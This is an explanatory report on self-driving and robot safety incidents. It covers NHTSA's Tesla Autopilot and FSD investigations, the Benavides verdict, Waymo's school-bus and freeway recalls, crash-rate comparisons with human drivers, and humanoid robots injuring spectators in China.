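The largest public record of people misusing a machine that steers itself involves Tesla's driver assistance. The misuse is mostly inattention, in which drivers stop watching the road even though they remain responsible for the car, as the Uber operator was in Tempe. The car then hits something an attentive person would have seen. Nothing in NHTSA's findings suggests that these drivers wanted to crash.

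The documented cases involve two products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. FSD also handles junctions, traffic lights and turns. In privately owned cars, both are Level 2 driver assistance. Autopilot did not run on a VLM, and the end-to-end network in newer versions of FSD is not necessarily one.

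### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after a Model S hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. It closed that case without identifying a defect trend, but added that a defect might still exist. It opened another investigation in August 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier crashes.

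That investigation ran until April 2024 and grew to cover 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that investigators set aside 489 of them because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
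| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the roadway | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident, and the car drifted off the road | 111 | 0 |

NHTSA said that foreseeable driver misuse had played an "apparent role" in the 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), lists 29 fatal crashes among all 956, but that is the wrong number for misuse because it includes 15 crashes that NHTSA excluded from its findings and one that involved an early version of FSD.

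NHTSA also counted 49 injuries in the frontal crashes, probably an undercount because its table records injuries only for crashes up to August 2022. In March 2023, a Model Y on a North Carolina highway hit a child getting off a school bus, and a helicopter took the child to hospital with serious injuries.

The best evidence of inattention is how long drivers had to react. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to someone watching the road. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. A car at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in five seconds. In 8 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than two seconds, and even an attentive driver might only have been able to make the collision less severe. In 135 crashes where the logs showed the driver's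 response, 82 per cent of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

### Drivers who passed the attention check

NHTSA came closest to defining foreseeable misuse when it upgraded the investigation in June 2022. It wrote in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) that misuse by a driver "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the behaviour is foreseeable from the system's design or operation. A carmaker therefore can't defeat a defect finding just by showing that the driver did something wrong.

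Autopilot monitored attention mainly by checking whether the driver's hands were on the steering wheel. In 37 of 43 crashes with detailed logs, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before impact. NHTSA also had data from eleven crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, and nine had received no attention warning until the final minute before the crash. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact, which was too late for the driver to take over effectively.

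Most of these drivers kept a hand on the wheel, as the system checked for, rather than cheating it with a weight. But a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where a driver is looking. The misuse required no ingenuity and set off no alarm, which makes the manufacturer's share of responsibility larger.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use very freely. When a driver made a small steering correction, Autosteer resisted it and then switched off, which could discourage drivers from steering at all. The other systems NHTSA tested allowed the correction and then resumed lane centring automatically.

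Drivers could be confused about what the car was doing, because cruise control stayed on after Autosteer had switched off. The car kept its speed but no longer steered to stay in its lane. NHTSA examined 55 crashes that happened after Autosteer had switched off, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering overrode Autosteer.

### The recall and whether it worked

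On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering all its US models equipped with Autopilot. It made clear in the recall notice that it did not agree with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). The remedy was a software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) breaks into five parts:

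- an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, in which case an accidental steering override also switches off cruise control and the car slows noticeably
- stricter attention checks when a car approaches traffic controls away from motorways
- closer monitoring in the moments after a driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system has repeatedly had to lock out for inattention
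- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y

NHTSA opened a query into the recall remedy, a software update, on the same day it closed the main investigation. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the update, nine of them frontal. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records no injuries in any of the 20. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver who had turned it on could turn it off again while driving.

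In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with.

The update should be judged by whether crashes per mile fell, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update to check this. Twenty crashes alone do not establish that it failed, since nobody expected it to prevent every crash. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 per cent of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Software can reach nearly a whole fleet without garage visits even if the fix is weak, so this high completion rate doesn't show whether the update reduced crashes.

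### Full Self-Driving as one network

Version 12 of FSD introduced a single network for city streets, which Tesla trained on millions of video clips. Tesla extended the approach to motorways later in 2024. In the older design, engineers could write a rule that the car must stop at a red light, whereas the new network learns to do so from examples. To correct a mistake, engineers change the training and then check for regressions, meaning anything else that has become worse. Tesla uses the term "regression" so often in its internal documents that NHTSA has asked the company to define it.

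Two federal investigations concern FSD in private cars. The vehicle totals below count every car with the software, not cars that have failed.

| | Poor visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | October 2025 |
| Latest known stage | Engineering analysis, since March 2026 | Preliminary evaluation, as of September 2026 |
| Vehicles | 3,203,754 | 2,882,566 |
| Reports | 9, with 6 further crashes under review | 58 at opening, at least 80 by December 2025 |
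| Crashes | 9 | 14 at opening |
| People injured | 1 | 23 at opening |
| Deaths | 1 | None at opening |

The visibility figures come from the document NHTSA (2026) used to open the engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The opening figures for traffic violations also come from NHTSA. Just Auto reported the six further crashes.

Tesla began removing radar from its cars' driver assistance in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Separate software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the picture and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the software failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's own analysis suggested that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

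The only death in this investigation happened on November 28, 2023, when a Tesla using FSD hit a pedestrian in Arizona. Tesla had not yet released version 12 to ordinary customers, so the car was almost certainly not using that version's end-to-end network. Tesla submitted its crash report seven months later, in June 2024, and began updating the warning software the next day. It also told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify such crashes because of limits in its data, and the agency believes some may have gone unreported.

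A driver can compensate for a blinded camera only if they notice the warning. In its July 2026 letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency also demanded a list of every form of misuse that Tesla had considered while developing FSD.

Carrier Management reported that six of the crashes in the traffic-violation case happened after a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light. Some cars had stopped completely at the light before setting off, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese overview of the investigations. Even a driver who is watching the road may be too slow to stop a car that unexpectedly pulls away. Such a crash should not be called misuse, because the driver did what the manual asked and the software broke the law. NHTSA has asked Tesla for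 logs from the 30 seconds before each violation, including any demand that the driver take over, which should help distinguish these crashes from those caused by inattention.

The rise from 58 reports to 80 is weaker evidence of a worsening problem than it looks, because publicity about an investigation tends to prompt complaints. All Global News' *Tesla FSD Red Light & Lane Crossing Complaints Surge* lists 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and 4 from the media. Drivers had filed 44 complaints when the case opened, so they account for 18 of the 22 additional reports.

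The injury counts also leave out a June 2025 incident, described by Sina, in which a Tesla using FSD drove onto a railway line in Pennsylvania. The occupants got out a few minutes before a freight train hit the car.

Three more fatal crashes have since appeared in partly redacted federal crash reports (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Like other reports filed under NHTSA's order, these don't establish that the software caused the crash or that the driver was looking away.

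### The Benavides verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was badly injured.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

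Tesla argued that the driver, not a design defect, caused the crash, as CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports. It also pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that even the name Autopilot was misleading, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

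The jury's division of blame fits the idea of foreseeable misuse well. The jury put most of the blame on the driver, who had taken his eyes off the road, and still held the manufacturer partly responsible for the crash. But the verdict concerned only one crash, involving a 2019 car, and most of the damages were punitive.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief in which business groups argue that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be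 about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

### Warnings, names and crash rates

Tesla mainly argues that it tells drivers to stay attentive and that the law makes them responsible. This is true but incomplete. The instructions are in the manual and on the screen, and a driver who searches for a phone at 100 km/h has ignored them.

In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA quoted 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate. When a user asked on X about texting while using FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso with the seat leaned back and the steering wheel out of reach. This makes it hard for Tesla to argue that using a phone at the wheel is misuse it could not have predicted.

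Critics say Tesla's names for these systems also invite inattention. NHTSA agreed that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, whereas competitors use words such as "assist". In December 2025, a California administrative judge ruled that the name "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) was false. In February 2026, the state's DMV dropped a planned 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences after the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and labelled FSD "Supervised", Sina reports.

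Names such as "Autopilot" may well have misled people, but the crash data can't show how much they contributed, because every driver in NHTSA's investigation had both the name and the weak monitoring. The case against the monitoring design is stronger, because the logs show drivers passing the attention check and then failing to react for several seconds.

According to Sina, Tesla's figure as of May 2026 is one major collision for every 5.3 million miles driven on FSD, which the company says is far better than human drivers' rate. Critics object that people use driver assistance disproportionately on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

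An invented example shows how large that effect can be. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in cities and 0.5 on motorways, and drive 70 per cent of their miles in cities. Their overall rate is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55. A system with the same rates on each kind of road, but only 42 per cent of its miles in cities, would have an overall rate of 0.42 × 2 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 1.13. That is 27 per cent lower, even though the system is no safer on either kind of road.

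The 42 per cent is the share of FSD miles driven off motorways in Tesla's October 2026 report, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a persistent critic of the company. The newsletter also cites Tesla's claim of nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Road mix alone would not produce a gap that large in this example, because even a system used only on motorways would look about three times safer. Critics therefore need more than the road-mix objection to dispute the claim.

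NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives automatic crash data when an air bag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device fires, and that air bags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to police. Any comparison with Tesla's crash rate has to apply the same threshold to both sides. The rate also measures the software and a supervising driver together, so it leaves out crashes that the driver prevented by taking over in time. It could therefore be good evidence that supervised FSD is safe, but almost no evidence about the safety of FSD on its own.

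Motorhead reports 414 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with air bag deployment on roads other than motorways in the first nine months of 2026, up 186 per cent in a year, and 536 on motorways, up 160 per cent. These increases don't account for growth in miles driven, so they don't show whether the crash rate rose. Roads other than motorways account for 44 per cent of these crashes, close to their 42 per cent share of FSD miles, though the crash count appears to include Autopilot and the mileage does not.

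NHTSA found that Autopilot's design allowed a predictable kind of inattention, and that people died in crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided or made less severe. It did not establish whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, and said that gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate uncertain.

### When no driver is left

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Model Y cars in Austin in June 2025. On September 3, 2026, it added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Nobody in a Cybercab can be blamed for failing to supervise it, so Tesla and its remote staff are responsible for driving errors.

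Those staff can also make mistakes, and a person steering by video from a control room can be distracted like any other driver. In July 2026, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four new Tesla robotaxi crash reports to NHTSA, one of them classed as a collision involving a remote operator.

*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counted eight Cybercab crashes in the first two months. How bad that is depends on how many cars were running. NHTSA estimates the Cybercab population at 1,000, but *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (NOTUS, 2026) reported that only dozens went into service on the first day. Eight crashes would be fewer than one per hundred cars if 1,000 were running, but about one for every six cars if only 50 were.

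Individual reports can be just as hard to interpret. In September 2026, a driverless Model Y in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 47 km/h with two riders inside, and one later reported seeking medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* gives the federal label as a minor injury with hospitalisation, which would also cover a collision with another car.

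NHTSA is also weighing a petition about speeding in school zones. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency must decide whether to investigate by about January 21, 2027.

On the day the Cybercab launched, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification of the car. US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the agency checks afterwards. Many of those standards assume a human driver. DaSilva (2026) explains in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* that Tesla's position is that the rules on manual controls do not apply to a car without them. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit is meant to examine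 the data behind the certification and how far it depended on treating standards as inapplicable.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, took a slower route by petitioning NHTSA and received approval in July 2026, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA is rewriting its standards on brake pedals, mirrors and other equipment to suit driverless cars, but that the current ones stay in force until it finishes.

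Even a clean result would not settle the main safety question, because a car with lawful brakes and mirrors can still run a red light. Outsiders may not learn much about the certification either. NHTSA followed the audit with an order requiring answers under oath, with up to $139 million in penalties at stake, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla replied to the agency's 21 questions, but the public version of its answers contained no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

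## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta and encountered a school bus letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so other traffic had to wait. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near the students, and drove away down the bus's left side. No one was injured. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on October 17 covering an estimated 2,000 cars, which it described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

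NHTSA suspected that this case was not the only one, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by late November, according to an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said that one car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road, having just crossed in front of the car (Campus Safety, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*).

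Nobody had attacked or misused these cars. They broke the law because of a fault in software that the whole fleet shared.

### An old rule and a new release

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Those features caused no school bus violations until a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known case to September 22.

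Engineers would call this a regression, because a change to another part of the software made an old rule about priority vehicles dangerous. The rule, which was meant to avoid delaying a bus, also resembles the design choices behind the Uber and Cruise crashes, where engineers had tried to prevent needless braking and blocked lanes.

Ordinary road testing would probably have missed the fault. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between September 25 and November 14, while its fleet drove roughly 14 million miles, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A company that drove 100,000 test miles, the minimum California now requires before a newcomer can carry the public, would have about an 8 per cent chance of encountering an event that rare. Counting violations that weren't ticketed would raise the chance somewhat. Waymo's whole fleet drove enough miles to receive nearly two citations a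 week at the same rate.

### The fix and the violations that followed

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed an update on every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took precedence over moving out of the way. On December 10, more than three weeks later, it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 driving systems.

The violations continued. A spokesperson for the Austin district said that its 20th citation came after Waymo had announced the fix, Campus Safety reported. The district told Reuters that Waymo had refused its request to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off.

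The immediate cause of one later case was different: a remote assistance agent gave the car a wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading students on the other side of the road. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's preliminary account of the incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not yet give a probable cause.

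The November update corrected how the software ranked two goals, but it could not have corrected that answer, which came after the car had stopped and sent the right question. A company can therefore fix the defect named in a recall while its cars still break the same law for another reason. Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning, so human drivers did no better at that stop, but their mistakes did not come from a shared system.

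On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, about three quarters of the company's fleet according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query can lead NHTSA to seek another recall, but it isn't a finding that the first one failed.

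"Most" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. If violations had continued at a constant weekly rate, about four in five would have come after the fix, even allowing for school holidays. A bare majority would therefore be consistent with a substantial improvement. Outsiders can't work out the actual share because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

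Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging if the record is complete, but the period includes the summer school holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. A full count of violations has to come from the cars' logs, which Waymo holds.

### Actual and potential severity

Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so the violations caused no known physical harm. It also argued that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people kept working while a car drove past a stopped bus. If that is right, a child would be hurt only if this second safeguard also failed.

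That argument is reasonable up to a point. A bus can hide a child until the child is almost in front of the car, and then the outcome depends mostly on speed. If a child steps out 5 metres ahead and the car starts braking a quarter of a second later at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 8 km/h stops in about 0.9 metres. At 40 km/h it would need nearly 12 metres, and it would hit the child at about 35 km/h, which is fast enough to kill. A car that has just set off from a standstill is closer to the lower speed, at least for the first few metres.

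In a separate crash in January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to less than 6 mph (10 km/h). According to the company's model, as reported by Education Week (2026), an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

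But Waymo's model compares a human driver and a robotaxi in the same situation, so it doesn't show whether the car should have been driving more slowly there. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times. Nothing published so far connects this crash to the school-bus fault.

The school-bus violations belong in a threat model even though they injured nobody. Grading their severity would require knowing the car's speed, its distance from the nearest child and whether the child was visible. NHTSA's account of the Atlanta incident gives none of these precisely.

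### Whether a VLM was involved

In the software that Waymo described in December 2025, the VLM for unusual scenes has a supporting role. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and its own driving data. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle might be physically clear, but the VLM can signal that the car should go another way. Another network combines this signal with the output of the faster sensor network, predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths. In 2024, Waymo had also published EMMA, a model built on Gemini that turned camera images directly into a planned path, but presented it as research and not as the software in its taxis.

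No source links the VLM to the school-bus fault. Waymo attributes the fault to a change in prediction and the rule about priority vehicles in its recall filing. Neither that filing, NHTSA's opening document, nor the NTSB's preliminary account mentions a VLM. Waymo wrote that the system "reasoned that it should proceed", but engineers also use "reasoned" for ordinary planning software. The question sent to remote staff in Austin is not evidence of a VLM's involvement either, since a conventional program can send a fixed sentence.

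The case is good evidence about fleet-wide faults in automated driving, but not about the reliability of VLMs. VLMs are good at tasks like recognising what a flashing bus means, but that doesn't show that one was involved in the fault. Waymo also published its description after the faulty release, which may have had different components.

### Other faults shared by a fleet

Waymo has recalled its software several times since, and a smaller company, Avride, has recalled its own. The table shows how the remedies differed.

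| Recall | Fault | Systems or vehicles | Incidents cited | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 flooded road | Limits on where and when cars drive, until a final fix |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | Software update and operational changes |
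| Avride, August 2026 | Changing lanes or veering without leaving enough room | 223 | 16 crashes in the related investigation | Software update |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries | No freeway driving, until a final fix |

For the construction-zone recall, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that six cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs in April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area had driven between the cones marking a closed lane in May. In the Bay Area cases, the software had again ranked its goals badly, giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and began returning cars to freeways on June 25.

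The fix did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. They entered them eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. After California barred it from the state's freeways on November 11, Waymo also withdrew from freeways in its other markets. It was the second halt to Waymo's freeway service in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The other recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already fixed when it filed the notice (Rivers, 2026).

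These cases show that a software recall can reach every car in under two weeks and still fail if engineers have missed a cause of the behaviour. They may learn that they missed one only when the behaviour happens again. Keeping cars away from the hazard is a cruder remedy, but it depends much less on understanding the fault. Waymo did this after a car encountered floodwater on April 20, 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company applied the new limits to all affected cars that day.

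The Austin school district had asked for the same kind of remedy. School buses run at known times, so Waymo could have kept its cars off the road during those hours, though it would have lost business. Because violations continued after the update, granting the district's request would have been safer until Waymo could show that the repair had worked.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, many of them in Dallas, in which the company's cars had moved into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for them or struck objects partly blocking a lane. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in all 16, according to The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. One crash caused a minor injury. Avride told reporters that its rate of incidents per mile had steadily fallen. Monitors evidently don't catch every error, but the 16 crashes don't show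 how many others they prevented.

A robotaxi fleet can also fail by stopping in traffic. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymos blocked junctions. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a surge of these requests had caused delays. The software worked as designed, but the remote service could not keep up with the requests. In Wuhan, China, about a hundred robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic on March 31, 2026, some with passengers inside. Police attributed the stoppage to a system failure.

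A stationary car can still delay an ambulance. A republished Verge article mentions a report that a Waymo blocked one for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such events rarely appear in the federal data because NHTSA's order covers crashes. An attacker could also exploit a security flaw to stall cars deliberately, and one who controls a shared service may not need to break into each car.

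### Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers

This does not mean that Waymo's cars crash more than human drivers do. The company's latest comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts its own crashes regardless of fault. The last two columns below are our calculations from Waymo's percentages and differences.

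| Crash outcome | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | About 58 | About 3 |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | About 435 | About 78 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | About 1,030 | About 185 |

The 95 per cent figure therefore rests on about three crashes, a number small enough for chance to change it substantially. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, a 95 per cent interval around three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Against 58 expected crashes, that is a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent. The true interval is somewhat wider because the human benchmark is also an estimate. Even an 85 per cent reduction would be a large improvement, and the figures for air bags and injuries rest on many more crashes.

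Deaths are harder to compare because so few are expected. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so average drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, and probably fewer on city streets, where speeds are lower. A difference of one or two deaths could easily be due to chance.

Outsiders have checked parts of this work. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analysed Waymo's data for nearly 100 million miles and found 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). His analysis checks the arithmetic but uses the same records. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re instead used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. It found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Liability claims are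 a better indicator of fault than crash counts, but this study was not independent of Waymo.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. This limits the comparison to those roads but doesn't undermine it there. The empty cars that Jang studied are a more serious problem for the injury figures. They matter less for the air bag figure, which doesn't depend on whether anyone was in the car.

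An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared the cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, so the result cannot be extended to freeways, where the construction-zone incursions happened. The crash rate also excludes violations that don't end in a collision. A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still pass school buses illegally, and those violations could go unnoticed for a long time if the statistics cover only crashes.

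### Serious injuries and who caused them

It is hard to find clear cases where a Waymo was at fault for a serious injury. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the company's most serious crashes from part of 2025. The one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in Austin, where a front wheel came off a car and the passenger suffered a minor injury. A cyclist's lawsuit alleges brain and spinal injuries from a collision with Waymos that were blocking a bike lane in San Francisco.

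Several of the worst crashes involving Waymos began with another driver. In Los Angeles in July 2026, according to Waymo, a car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reported that a woman was critically injured and four other people needed treatment at the scene. Police were still investigating the cause. In Dallas the following month, police said a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that he died.

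Both crashes meet NHTSA's broad definition of involvement, so a database search for deaths involving Waymo would return the Dallas case regardless of what the robotaxi did. Waymo's latest comparison doesn't cover either crash because both happened after June 2026. If the company includes them in its next comparison, its count of serious crashes could rise from about three to about five even if its cars drive no differently.

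It would be just as wrong to dismiss such a case because another driver struck first, which is also how the Cruise crash in San Francisco began. An investigator still has to establish whether the Waymo could have braked or steered away, and whether it stayed still after the impact.

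## Humanoid robots that struck spectators, 2025–2026

Malls, museums and parks in China buy or rent humanoid robots to dance and perform martial arts, often close to children. Chinese news outlets have described four shows or rehearsals between November 2025 and June 2026 at which a robot hurt a spectator. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to cause harm.

| Place and date | What the robot did | Barrier | Injury |
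|---|---|---|---|
| Museum in Xiangyang, November 2025 | Kicked a five-year-old girl in the face | None, according to her mother | Cut lip needing three stitches, four milk teeth lost |
| Shopping centre in Chengdu, February 2026 | Left its planned path and knocked down an elderly spectator | None | Bruising |
| Shopping centre in Linyi, March 2026 | Hit a boy with its leg during a martial arts routine | A cordon, which the boy had crossed | Not specified |
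| Amusement park in Urumqi, June 2026 | Kicked a boy in the abdomen | No hard barrier | Pain, but no serious injury |

The Chengdu case comes from *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a survey of these accidents by the news magazine 中国新闻周刊. 胡's *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？* (2026), an article on who is liable for such accidents, describes the Linyi case. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry, *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), about another child, whom a dancing robot reportedly hit in the face. The entry is a machine-written summary, which is not enough to establish that the injury happened.

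### The girl in Xiangyang

On the morning of November 12, 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten trip to the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. The most detailed account is 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a newspaper report published that August. According to the girl's mother, who had watched the surveillance video, the children were standing around the robot when it approached under a staff member's control. It took two steps forward, lifted a leg and spun, and its foot hit the girl, who had not moved, on the upper lip.

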